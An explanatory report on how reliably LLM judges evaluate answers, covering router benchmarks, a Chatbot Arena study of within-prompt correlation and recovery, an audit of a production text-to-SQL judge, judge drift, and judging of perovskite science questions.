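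The extra reasoning didn't produce better answers. The middle model's win rate against the flagship was 37.5%, and it got 63 of the 90 checkable questions right, 18 fewer than the cheap model. Of the 22 questions that only one of these two models got right, the cheap model got 20 and the middle model got 2. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 8,000 tries. Reasoning usually helps with maths, so cut-off or badly formatted answers may partly explain the result, as they did in the Gemma 4 study, but LiteLLM doesn't report its token limit.

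A model with a lower list price can cost more to run if it uses more tokens. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons.

### Setting targets before the test

LiteLLM recommends fixing quality and savings targets before evaluating any router. It judged the semantic router against a minimum win rate of 45% and a minimum saving of 50%, with 95% confidence. At threshold 0.3, the router missed the savings target, with 47.5%. At threshold 0.2, it saved enough, but the lower end of its win-rate interval was 44.0%, so it failed there too. It would have passed at 0.2 with a minimum win rate of 44%, which someone who had already seen the results could easily have justified.

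Kumar and Saminathan also decided in advance to call a router equivalent to random allocation if the difference was reliably within five points. vLLM Semantic Router met that standard on one benchmark, WebArena, which tests models on web browsing tasks. They report that the result does not hold with a three-point margin.

A minimum win rate doesn't determine how many customers get a worse reply. With a 45% win rate, 10% of replies could be worse and the rest tie, or 55% could be worse and 45% better. The minimum also gets easier to reach as more requests go to the flagship, because those tie automatically. At threshold 0.3, the semantic router could reach 45% even with a win rate of only 39.6% on the requests it sends elsewhere. A company could instead limit the share of replies that the judge rates as worse, and separately limit the loss of correct answers on questions with an answer key.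 If it allowed a loss of three correct answers in 90, the fitted rule-based router, which lost 11, would fail regardless of the judge's ratings.

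## A Chatbot Arena test: overall agreement against choosing the better answer

LiteLLM reported its judge's reliability as one figure, 90% agreement with the answer key. Teams whose judges give numerical scores often rely on a similar figure, the correlation between the judge's scores and trusted ones. In March 2026 Eddie Landesberg, who develops software for calibrating LLM judges, tested whether that correlation shows how well a judge chooses between answers to the same prompt. He used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidate answers each. Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But picking the answer the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have.

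The four answers were hard to tell apart. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, wrote three of them, two with the same instructions but different random seeds and one with a more elaborate system prompt. The larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025, *Causal Judge Evaluation*).

### How a judge can agree overall and still choose badly

Some prompts get good answers from every model, and others get poor answers from every model. If a judge gives higher scores on the first kind of prompt, its scores rise and fall with the reference scores from prompt to prompt, even if it can't identify the better answer to a given prompt.

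Suppose a judge and a billing expert each score two replies to three customer requests:

| Request | Judge's scores (A, B) | Expert's scores (A, B) | Average, for both graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 92, 88 | 88, 92 | 90 |
| Double bill | 72, 68 | 68, 72 | 70 |
| Disputed contract | 42, 38 | 38, 42 | 40 |

Across the six replies, the correlation between judge and expert is 0.98. Yet the judge prefers the worse reply every time.

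Splitting each score into two parts separates these effects:

score = average score for the prompt + difference from that average

The within-prompt correlation uses only the differences. In the example it is −1, because the judge's score is 2 points above the average whenever the expert's is 2 points below it. In Landesberg's data it was 0.27.

His figures also show how much of the overall correlation came from each part. Let B be the share of a grader's variance that comes from differences between prompts, and W the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. Then

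overall correlation = r_between × √(B_judge × B_reference) + r_within × √(W_judge × W_reference)

Differences between answers to the same prompt made up 26% of the variance in the judge's scores and 19% in the reference scores. The second term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts get good answers, so a judge that chose between answers at random could still have reached about 0.41.

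### What recovery measures

Recovery compares the judge's choices with random and perfect ones:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks)

A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than a random pick, and 100% means it always finds the best answer. Landesberg's other results imply that, on a scale of 0 to 100, random picks averaged about 76, the judge's picks 78 and the best answers 85. The judge found the best of the four answers about 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

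When quality and scoring errors are normally distributed and no scores tie, expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, which would have given this judge 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties, though his data could also depart from these assumptions in other ways.

### Ties from coarse scores

The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave the same score to both answers in about 67% of pairs from the same prompt. When the scores differed, the judge ranked the pair correctly 67.6% of the time. If a coin flip settles each tie, the judge chooses correctly in

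0.67 × 50% + 0.33 × 67.6% = 55.8%

of pairs, not much better than flipping a coin every time.

A finer scale might not help much. In a simulation with fixed scoring noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 possible values and 40.8% with five. The real judge probably lost more than the simulated one because it gave most answers one of a few scores.

Landesberg also had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. On a sample of 500 prompts, this reduced the share with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%. But the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties didn't lead to better choices. Scoring every answer once, then rescoring the top two if they were close, gave an accuracy of 51.0% with fewer than half as many calls to the judge.

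### Easy pairs inflate agreement

The dataset contained a fifth answer to each prompt, from a Llama model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. When Landesberg included these answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The judge and the four ordinary answers had not changed, so the judge was no better at choosing among those four.

The share of untied pairs that the judge ranked correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2% because the mix of pairs changed. Five answers, one of them misleading, form ten pairs. Six of these contain two ordinary answers, and ties remove about two thirds of the six, leaving two. The other four contain the misleading answer, and nearly all of them remain because the judge rarely gives it the same score as an ordinary one. The judge ranked 98.2% of these easier pairs correctly. Two pairs at 67.6% and four at 98.2% average 88%.

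Recovery also has this problem. It rose from 21.0% to 67.2% when the fifth answer was included, because a random pick would then be misleading one time in five and the judge gets credit for avoiding that. A company that wants to know whether its judge can compare Haiku's replies with Opus's should therefore test it on replies from those two models, without adding deliberately broken ones.

### Pairwise judging helped with two answers but not with four

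Asking the judge to compare two answers directly forces it to look for a difference. On matched pairs, this raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. That is far more than breaking ties at random could achieve, so the judge must have detected differences that its separate scores didn't show.

The improvement didn't appear in a stricter test with four answers. Landesberg had two models score each answer on its own, then compare every pair, which takes six comparisons per prompt. He also calculated the result of using only four of the six.

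| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Using all six comparisons lowered recovery for both judges and took more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign of the large gain seen with two answers. This is possibly because choosing between two answers takes one verdict, while six verdicts can contradict each other, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Answer order can also sway each verdict, as it did in the LiteLLM benchmark.

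*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents, systems that search for evidence and write reports, also picked out the verified answer less accurately from a larger set of candidates than from a pair. The drop was smaller when the judges compared only the final reports than when they also assessed the agents' steps.

A cascade that chooses between one reply from a cheap model and one from a strong model is closer to the two-answer test. With three or more models in the pool, the company would need to test its own comparison method, since a good result on pairs may not hold for larger sets.

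### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

If a judge is too generous, a company can use trusted labels to convert its scores, for example turning every 80 into a 70 and every 60 into a 45. Causal Judge Evaluation develops this method, which can correct the judge's average scores. But the conversion is monotone, meaning that it never reverses the order of two scores, so the answer that scored highest still does, and answers that tied still tie.

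Landesberg applied such a conversion to five judges. It improved their overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points. A team that tracked only overall correlation would report a clear improvement, even though the judge made almost exactly the same choices as before.

A conversion that also uses each answer's length can change the order. This raised average recovery by 2.6 points by breaking ties, but lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly by 3.7 points.

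### Five judges compared

Landesberg ran the five judges on the same sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Correct when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
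| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It ranked the judges correctly by recovery, so it was somewhat useful for choosing among them. But it overstated how much of the possible gain each judge would deliver, while the within-prompt correlation was within about six points of recovery for every judge.

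When they gave two answers different scores, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were correct about equally often. But Claude Sonnet 4 gave different scores for only 40% of pairs, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2. Its untied pairs were probably the easier ones, so the two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, but its frequent ties help explain why it recovered much less.

The table shows that a strong judge can recover most of the gain. All five models are now old, and newer judges may well do better.

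### The reference scores came from GPT-5

GPT-5 provided the reference scores in this test, although Chatbot Arena is known for human votes. Landesberg and Narayan took only the prompts from Arena, generated new answers and had GPT-5 score each one from 0 to 100. The page for their software, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, also names GPT-5 as the source of the trusted scores. Landesberg's March paper can give the impression that the main labels were human, because it describes a further test against GPT-5.2's scores as evidence that the problem isn't specific to human labels.

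It is less clear which model was the main judge. An appendix lists it as GPT-5. If so, the study compared GPT-5 with itself, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 79.8% recovery in the four-answer test. GPT-4.1-nano, the judge in the earlier benchmark, seems a better fit. When Landesberg compared GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5.2, the correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as the main judge's.

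The 21% therefore measures how much of the possible improvement in GPT-5's scores the judge achieved. Users might have preferred different answers. GPT-5.2's lead over the other judges is also hard to interpret, because it is closely related to GPT-5, which produced the reference scores, and may have similar preferences.

Random variation in GPT-5's scores also complicates the result. Landesberg and Narayan scored each answer only once, at a setting where repeated scores can differ. This noise lowers the overall correlation a little and the within-prompt correlation much more, because real differences within prompts are so small. If noise made up 5% of the variance in the reference scores, it would make up about a quarter of the variance within prompts. Some of the "best" answers would then have scored highest only by chance, which no judge could predict, and the true recovery would be higher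 than 21%.

Any set of scores can be split into prompt averages and within-prompt differences, but the size of each part can vary. Two smaller tests give some idea of how much. On 512 maths problems with an answer key, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was about 30%. The two correlations were closer than in the Arena test because 70% of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same problem. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings from human annotators, recovery was 49.5% with two answers per prompt. Weak selection therefore isn't limited to GPT-5's scores, but 21% is a poor estimate of recovery with other answers and graders.

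### What this implies for escalation

Landesberg tested choosing between finished answers, so applying his result to cascades, which decide whether to call a stronger model, is an inference. But the two problems have the same structure, because the benefit of escalating is the difference in quality between two models' answers to the same request. Anything that raises or lowers the quality of both answers equally leaves that difference unchanged.

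Suppose the cheap model's reply about a disputed contract deserves 40 points and the strong model's would deserve 45. For a request about a double bill, the cheap model's reply deserves 70 and the strong model's would deserve 95. A cascade that escalates when the cheap reply scores below 60 escalates the contract request and gains 5 points. It accepts the cheap reply about the bill, where escalating would have gained 25. Like FrugalGPT, this cascade uses only the current reply's score, so it would escalate the wrong request even if the judge scored every reply perfectly.

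How often this happens depends on the strong model. If it answers almost everything well, a low score for the cheap model's reply does mean that switching to the strong model would help a lot, and agreement about which requests go badly is what the cascade needs. If both models tend to fail on the same requests, as Bouchard's results on longer cascades suggest, the score is a much weaker guide to how much the strong model would help.

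The most relevant evidence in Landesberg's study concerns when to use a better judge. He had the cheap judge choose the best answer for three quarters of the prompts and the reference model choose for the rest. Sending the reference model the prompts where the cheap judge's top two scores were closest gave an average quality of 80.0, hardly better than the 79.8 from sending prompts at random. Perfect selection of prompts would have given 83.6. Asking the cheap judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score, then sending the prompts with the widest intervals, gave 80.8, about a quarter of the possible improvement over random selection. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but their relative widths still helped identify which prompts to send.

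Routing labels can also depend on differences between the scores a judge gives to answers to the same prompt. If a rule escalates only when the expensive model's answer scores higher, a tie assigns the request to the cheap model. A judge that often gives ties would therefore produce labels that favour the cheap model, whether or not its answers are as good.

To check for this, a company could run both models on a few hundred of the same requests and have billing experts score both replies. For each request, it would subtract the cheap model's score from the strong model's, once using the experts' scores and once using the judge's. The correlation between the two sets of differences shows whether the judge's scores identify the requests that benefit from the strong model. The share of requests on which the judge gives both replies the same score shows how often it offers no guidance.

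## A text-to-SQL pipeline: auditing a judge already in production

Few teams publish how often a judge they already rely on agrees with people. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) did so in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, which covers a telecoms pipeline that turns questions into database queries. Analysts had noticed that the judge kept rejecting good queries. On a sample drawn mostly from queries the judge had failed, its kappa with human labels was 0.04, barely above chance. On a second sample, which the paper describes as random, kappa was 0.42.

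### The pipeline and its human labels

The pipeline, SynCA, produces English questions paired with SQL queries. The queries run on a table of 604,146 artificial customer records that copies the structure and quirks of a real table. The output controls what an internal tool with about 30 daily users accepts, and some of it becomes training data for in-house models, so the judge's mistakes affect both the tool and the models.

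GPT-5.4 writes a question. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write a query for it, and if at least two queries return the same rows, the question-query pair moves on. Otherwise the models debate for up to two rounds, and o1 decides the outcome. Of 1,598 pairs, 1,482 passed these stages. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the table's description, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. It marks the query as faithful to the question, unfaithful, or faithful with a minor issue. Liu and colleagues count a query with a minor issue as a pass.

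Two of the researchers labelled 234 pairs and settled their disagreements by discussion. An outside annotator, who saw neither their labels nor the judges' verdicts, later agreed with them on 95.7% of the pairs (kappa 0.85).

### Why the two samples gave different results

The published error rates imply these counts for the first sample:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
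| Good queries | 44 | 148 | 192 |
| Bad queries | 6 | 36 | 42 |

The judge had a sensitivity of 23% (44 of 192) and a specificity of 86% (36 of 42). It agreed with the human labels on 80 of 234 queries, or 34.2%. Expected agreement by chance is 31.6%, so kappa is only 0.04.

The sampling accounts for much of the low sensitivity. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 100 of 1,000 good queries, or 10%. If an auditor picks all 100 of those and only 30 of the 900 that the judge passed, the judge appears to fail 77% of good queries in the sample. The sample here was skewed in the same way, because the researchers deliberately chose queries that the judge had failed.

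Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are, but about 18% of the queries were bad in both samples, so that can't explain the difference. If the judge caught bad queries at the same rate in both, a kappa of 0.42 means it wrongly failed roughly a quarter of the good queries in the second sample, compared with three quarters in the first.

The second sample may not be random, however. Of the sample's 200 queries, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model Liu and colleagues tested as a replacement judge, had marked exactly 140 faithful, 40 unfaithful and 20 as having a minor issue. Qwen marked about 10% of the whole pool unfaithful and 4% minor, so a random sample should have about 21 and 9 instead of 40 and 20. The round numbers suggest that someone took a fixed number from each group. In that case, 0.42 isn't the judge's kappa on ordinary traffic either. After weighting the sample to match the pool,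 Liu and colleagues estimate that about 9% of the benchmark's queries are unfaithful, half the share in the sample.

An enriched sample is still useful for finding out why a judge fails. This one gave the researchers 148 wrongly failed queries to read.

### A rule that nobody had written

Most of those 148 had the same cause. One column of the table gives each customer a grade of A, B, C, D, E or z, or is left empty. E means "other" and z means "not provided", and both are valid codes. If a question asks for average data use by grade, a correct query returns a row for every code, so E and z appear in the preview. The judge failed queries like this for including grades it classed as invalid, although the question hadn't excluded any.

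Liu and colleagues call this "grade hallucination" and attribute 98 of the 148 wrong failures (66%) to it. That share is uncertain. They sorted the judge's written reasons by searching for key phrases, then had GPT-4o-mini repeat the work as a second coder. GPT-4o-mini put only 68% of the researchers' grade-hallucination cases in the same category. It was also the model under audit, although the paper describes the second coder as different from any audited judge.

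Stronger judges also apply requirements they weren't given. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each consisting of an AI agent's output, one written requirement and a human label. The best model's average of sensitivity and specificity was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding. The two main kinds of error were accepting partial evidence as full compliance and "requirement expansion", where the judge applies a condition that the requirement doesn't mention, such as particular wording. On coding, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory.

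Judges can also disregard the criterion in their prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did for answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers from a LLaMA model.

### What a new prompt could fix

Liu and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o-mini's prompt on the enriched sample:

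| Prompt | Kappa | Good queries failed | Bad queries passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| Reason step by step | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| Define what counts as unfaithful | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
| Leave out the result preview | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Fail only for breaking a constraint stated in the question | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |

Leaving out the preview removed the rows that triggered the invented rule and corrected 93 of the 98 grade cases. The last prompt also corrected 93 while keeping the preview, so removing the preview wasn't the only fix.

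But every new prompt made the judge pass most of the bad queries. Without the preview, it passed about 25 of the 42, compared with 6 under the original prompt. For a company that wants to keep bad queries out of its training data, this could be worse than the original fault, even though kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.37.

A prompt that helps one judge may not help another. Leaving out the preview slightly lowered kappa for both Qwen and Claude Opus 4.7, and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.79 for both, but these differences could be due to chance. Peng and colleagues found that a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

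### Qwen or Opus?

With the original prompt, the replacement judges did much better than GPT-4o-mini:

| Judge | Kappa, enriched sample | Kappa, second sample | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The enriched sample is unfair to GPT-4o-mini because the researchers chose it for that model's failures, not the others'. The second sample is fairer, and Qwen still leads by a large margin there.

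By these figures, a Qwen call costs 1/300 as much as an Opus call, but that ratio is rough. An average call used 2,047 input tokens and 284 output tokens. At the paper's Opus prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, 1,000 calls cost $52, so the paper's figure of $30 seems to leave out the output tokens. At the $4 and $20 that Anthropic charges for the newer Opus 5.5, 1,000 calls would cost about $14. The Qwen figure assumes a graphics processor rented at $0.30 an hour with enough work to keep it busy. Renting one around the clock costs $7.20 a day, as much as 240 Opus calls at the paper's $0.03 each.

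The similar kappas don't show that Qwen and Opus are equally accurate, because the two judges gave different verdicts on only 13 queries in the enriched sample, and those split 7 to 6. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on 382 other queries, with an analysis they had fixed in advance. The judges disagreed on 96 of these, which the team labelled by hand. Qwen matched the human label on 57 and Opus on 39.

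If the judges were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so it doesn't establish that Qwen is better. It doesn't establish a tie either, because the 95% interval for the difference in kappa runs from 0.20 in Opus's favour to 0.28 in Qwen's. Liu and colleagues estimate that detecting a true difference of 0.10 would take about 380 cases.

The two judges disagreed on pass or fail for only 56 of the 1,241 queries in the pool that both graded. At least 40 of the 96 disputes must therefore be about whether a passing query had a minor issue, a distinction the kappas in the table ignore.

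To show that Qwen is good enough, the company would have to decide before the test how much worse than Opus it could acceptably be. Kumar and Saminathan set such a limit in advance when they compared routers with random allocation. Liu and colleagues chose Qwen for its cost. Their test doesn't rule out a kappa 0.2 below Opus's, so the choice is sensible if the company could tolerate a gap that large.

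### When a second judge helps

Combining GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini gave worse results than using GPT-5.4-mini alone, which had a kappa of 0.63. Kappa was 0.57 when a query failed only if both judges failed it, and 0.07 when it failed if either judge failed it. The judges disagreed on 154 queries. GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of these and GPT-4o-mini on 12. Compared with always trusting GPT-5.4-mini, a rule for settling these disagreements could gain at most 12 correct verdicts and could lose up to 142.

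GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed on only 19 queries, split 12 to 7. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of hard cases, where each judge can catch some of the other's mistakes. Two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time, so the result gives little reason to discard either one.

They then combined GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus, and left any query on which the three disagreed to a person:

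| Rule | Kappa on the queries it decides | Share decided without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 0.716 | 100% |
| Majority of three | 0.731 | 100% |
| Unanimity of three | 0.788 | 89.7% |
| Unanimity of four, including GPT-4o-mini | 0.833 | 29.0% |

Majority voting adds only 0.015 to Qwen's kappa. The other 0.057 of the gain comes from leaving 24 disputed queries, or 10.3%, to people. On the remaining 210, all three judges give the same verdict, so Qwen alone would also score 0.788 there. The other two judges contribute by identifying which queries a person needs to review.

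For that purpose, Opus may not be worth its price. Running all three judges costs $31 per 1,000 queries, of which GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen together account for $1.40. Those two already disagreed with each other on 19 of the 24 disputed queries.

Unlike some methods for judges that abstain, unanimity comes with no guaranteed error rate, and it misses mistakes that all the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how common such mistakes are. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about

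k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel's majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points. The sentences came from a collection made for studying human disagreement, so some of the "errors" are probably reasonable readings.

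Peng and colleagues emphasise that strong judges' errors overlap little. The average overlap among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 was 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. But if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%. So these judges share some mistakes, though a panel of them could still catch many.

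Asking the same judge again helps less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took repeated votes from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on a difficult set of answer pairs. Going from one vote to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it mostly repeated its own errors.

### Mistakes in the answer key

An answer key avoids the judge's errors but can contain mistakes by the people who wrote it. Liu and colleagues ran their four judges on BIRD-financial, a set of 106 questions about a bank's database with reference queries written by experts. Sixty-five of those reference queries were marked wrong by at least one judge. Two of the researchers read all 65 and found 27 faulty queries, 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. An outside annotator confirmed 23 of the 27, so between 22% and 25% of the reference queries appear to be wrong.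 In one plain mistake, the question is about 2 September 1998, but the reference query selects 20 August 1997. In another, the question is about the oldest person, but the query returns the youngest.

Qwen caught 85% of the 27 faulty queries, the most of any judge. This overstates its detection rate, because the researchers read only queries that at least one judge had failed, so the count leaves out any fault that all four judges missed. Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues had earlier checked all 106 questions by hand for *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024). They found 22 wrong reference queries, and 52 questions with a fault in either the wording or the query. The similar totals of 27 and 22 faulty queries are reassuring, though the two audits may not have found the same faults.

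Three of the four judges also failed a larger share of good queries on this database than on the company's own. The share rose from 4.7% to 17.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 3.7% to 7.5% for Qwen and from 1.6% to 7.5% for Opus. GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 77.1% to 5.7%, but the first figure comes from the sample chosen for its failures. A judge that does well on one database therefore needs a new check before it grades queries on another.

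Faulty answer keys can change which system looks best. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of 498 BIRD examples and 62.8% of 121 examples from another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and SQL experts made the final decisions. The count includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. The researchers then corrected the 48 faulty examples in a set of 100 from BIRD and reran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. Other systems moved up or down by as many as nine places.

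CHESS was right more often than the original answer key showed. On 12 questions, its result changed from wrong to right when only the reference query changed, and 11 of its original answers already matched the corrected query. Another system scored lower after the corrections, partly because it had made the same mistake as the annotators, who forgot to remove duplicates from a count. Routing labels built from the original key would favour models that share its errors.

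### When the judge changes

Liu and colleagues repeat their audit whenever the table or the judge's version changes. They may not always know when the judge's version has changed, because Anthropic and Google didn't provide dated versions of the models they used.

A judge's scores can shift a lot within a week. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026) had LLM judges grade 17 banking presentations out of 100. Claude Sonnet gave them an average of 86.8 and marked five as ready to send. Five days later it gave the same files an average of 73.8 and marked none as ready. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but it may have been the settings, the judge's access to tools or the model version. Scores also differed, by less, between two simultaneous runs of Claude Opus on identical files. The researchers estimate that a single presentation's score has to change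 by about 8 points to exceed this noise.

Changing the judge had an even larger effect. Eight judges scored the seventeen presentations from a late stage of the project, and their averages ranged from 75.5 to 93.4. The choice of judge explained 59% of the variation in scores, while differences between the presentations explained only 14%. Three judges marked nine or ten presentations as ready to send, and three others marked none. After changing judges, a company would have to reset its cascade's threshold. Gibert and colleagues had no human grades, so their results don't show which judges were closest to the right level.

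*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. The company keeps a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge rescore some of them. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed. If scores fall only on live answers, the product has probably got worse.

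Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through simulated streams of 1,200 answers. The new judge scored most criteria higher, by up to 7 points out of 100. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five live answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 live answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

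A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate either. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Only 2 of 18 upgrades produced a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

A judge's agreement with people can also fall when the judge stays the same but the cases it grades change. *PromptOps* (2026) includes this in its definition of "judge drift". A new router can cause this by changing which requests go to the cheap model, so the judge's error rates on that model's earlier answers may no longer apply.

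## Perovskite questions and a legal exam: judges against expert standards

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested LLM judges on questions such as the median efficiency of solar cells described in hundreds of papers. Reading such an answer doesn't show whether it is right, whereas someone who knows SQL can check most queries by reading them, as the labellers of the telecoms pipeline did. With the correct answer in its prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the answer key almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98. Without that answer, kappa fell to 0.56, and giving the judge passages from the papers barely helped.

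### Three things a judge might see

Perovskites are a family of crystals that researchers use to make experimental solar cells. The answers to the study's 755 questions include figures from single papers, counts of papers that meet a condition, median efficiencies for groups of cells, and trends over several years. The answer key comes from database queries over 45,441 records of real cells, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

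Six systems answered every question. They all used the open model Qwen3-14B to write the answers and differed only in the information they gave it. One relied on what the model had learned in training, four searched the papers in different ways, and the sixth could also query the database. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct.

Each judge then marked every answer right or wrong under three conditions. In the first, it received the correct answer and the permitted margin of error. In the second, it received the passages the system had retrieved, along with any database queries and their results. In the third, it received only the question and the answer.

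| Judge | What it sees | Kappa | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.33 |
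| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.07 |

Raw agreement would hide much of this because most answers are wrong. A judge that marked every answer wrong would agree with the key 79.6% of the time. Opus with neither aid agreed 84.9% of the time, and Qwen3-14B only 55.2%.

The average score can be just as misleading. With the retrieved material, Opus estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure. Rejecting correct answers lowered its estimate by 6.8 percentage points, but accepting wrong ones raised it by 7.1, so the errors nearly cancelled. A cascade acts on each verdict separately, so an accurate average wouldn't help it.

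### Ranking the six systems

Kendall's tau, in the last column, measures how well the judge's ranking of the systems matches the true one. It compares the order of every pair of systems in the two rankings:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Six systems form 15 pairs. Opus ordered all 15 correctly when it had the correct answers. With the retrieved material, it reversed one pair, two search systems whose true accuracies were 0.7 points apart. With neither, it ordered 13 pairs correctly and reversed two, which gives (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

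Qwen3-14B with neither aid ordered 8 pairs of systems correctly and 7 incorrectly. It gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although that system had the lowest true accuracy of the six (4.2%) and the database system had the highest (52.6%). A smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, made the same mistake and had a tau of 0.20.

A single misplaced system accounts for most of what Han, Zhou and Yuan call an inverted leaderboard. Moving the last system to first place reverses five pairs, so among the other five systems, Qwen3-14B got 8 of the 10 pairs right and Qwen3-8B got 9. The small judges ranked the systems with access to evidence fairly well but failed badly on the one without it. That is still a serious failure for a company with a cascade, because its first model may well answer from memory, the cheapest option.

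### Why a judge that can't solve the question grades plausibility

A judge that can solve a question can compare its own solution with the answer. If it can't, it has to rely on other clues, such as whether the number is in the usual range and whether the answer sounds like an expert's. Suppose the true median efficiency is 15.2% and an answer gives 17.1%. Both are ordinary values for perovskite cells, so the wrong answer looks plausible. A judge that relies on such clues passes right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so its kappa is close to 0 whether it is strict or lenient.

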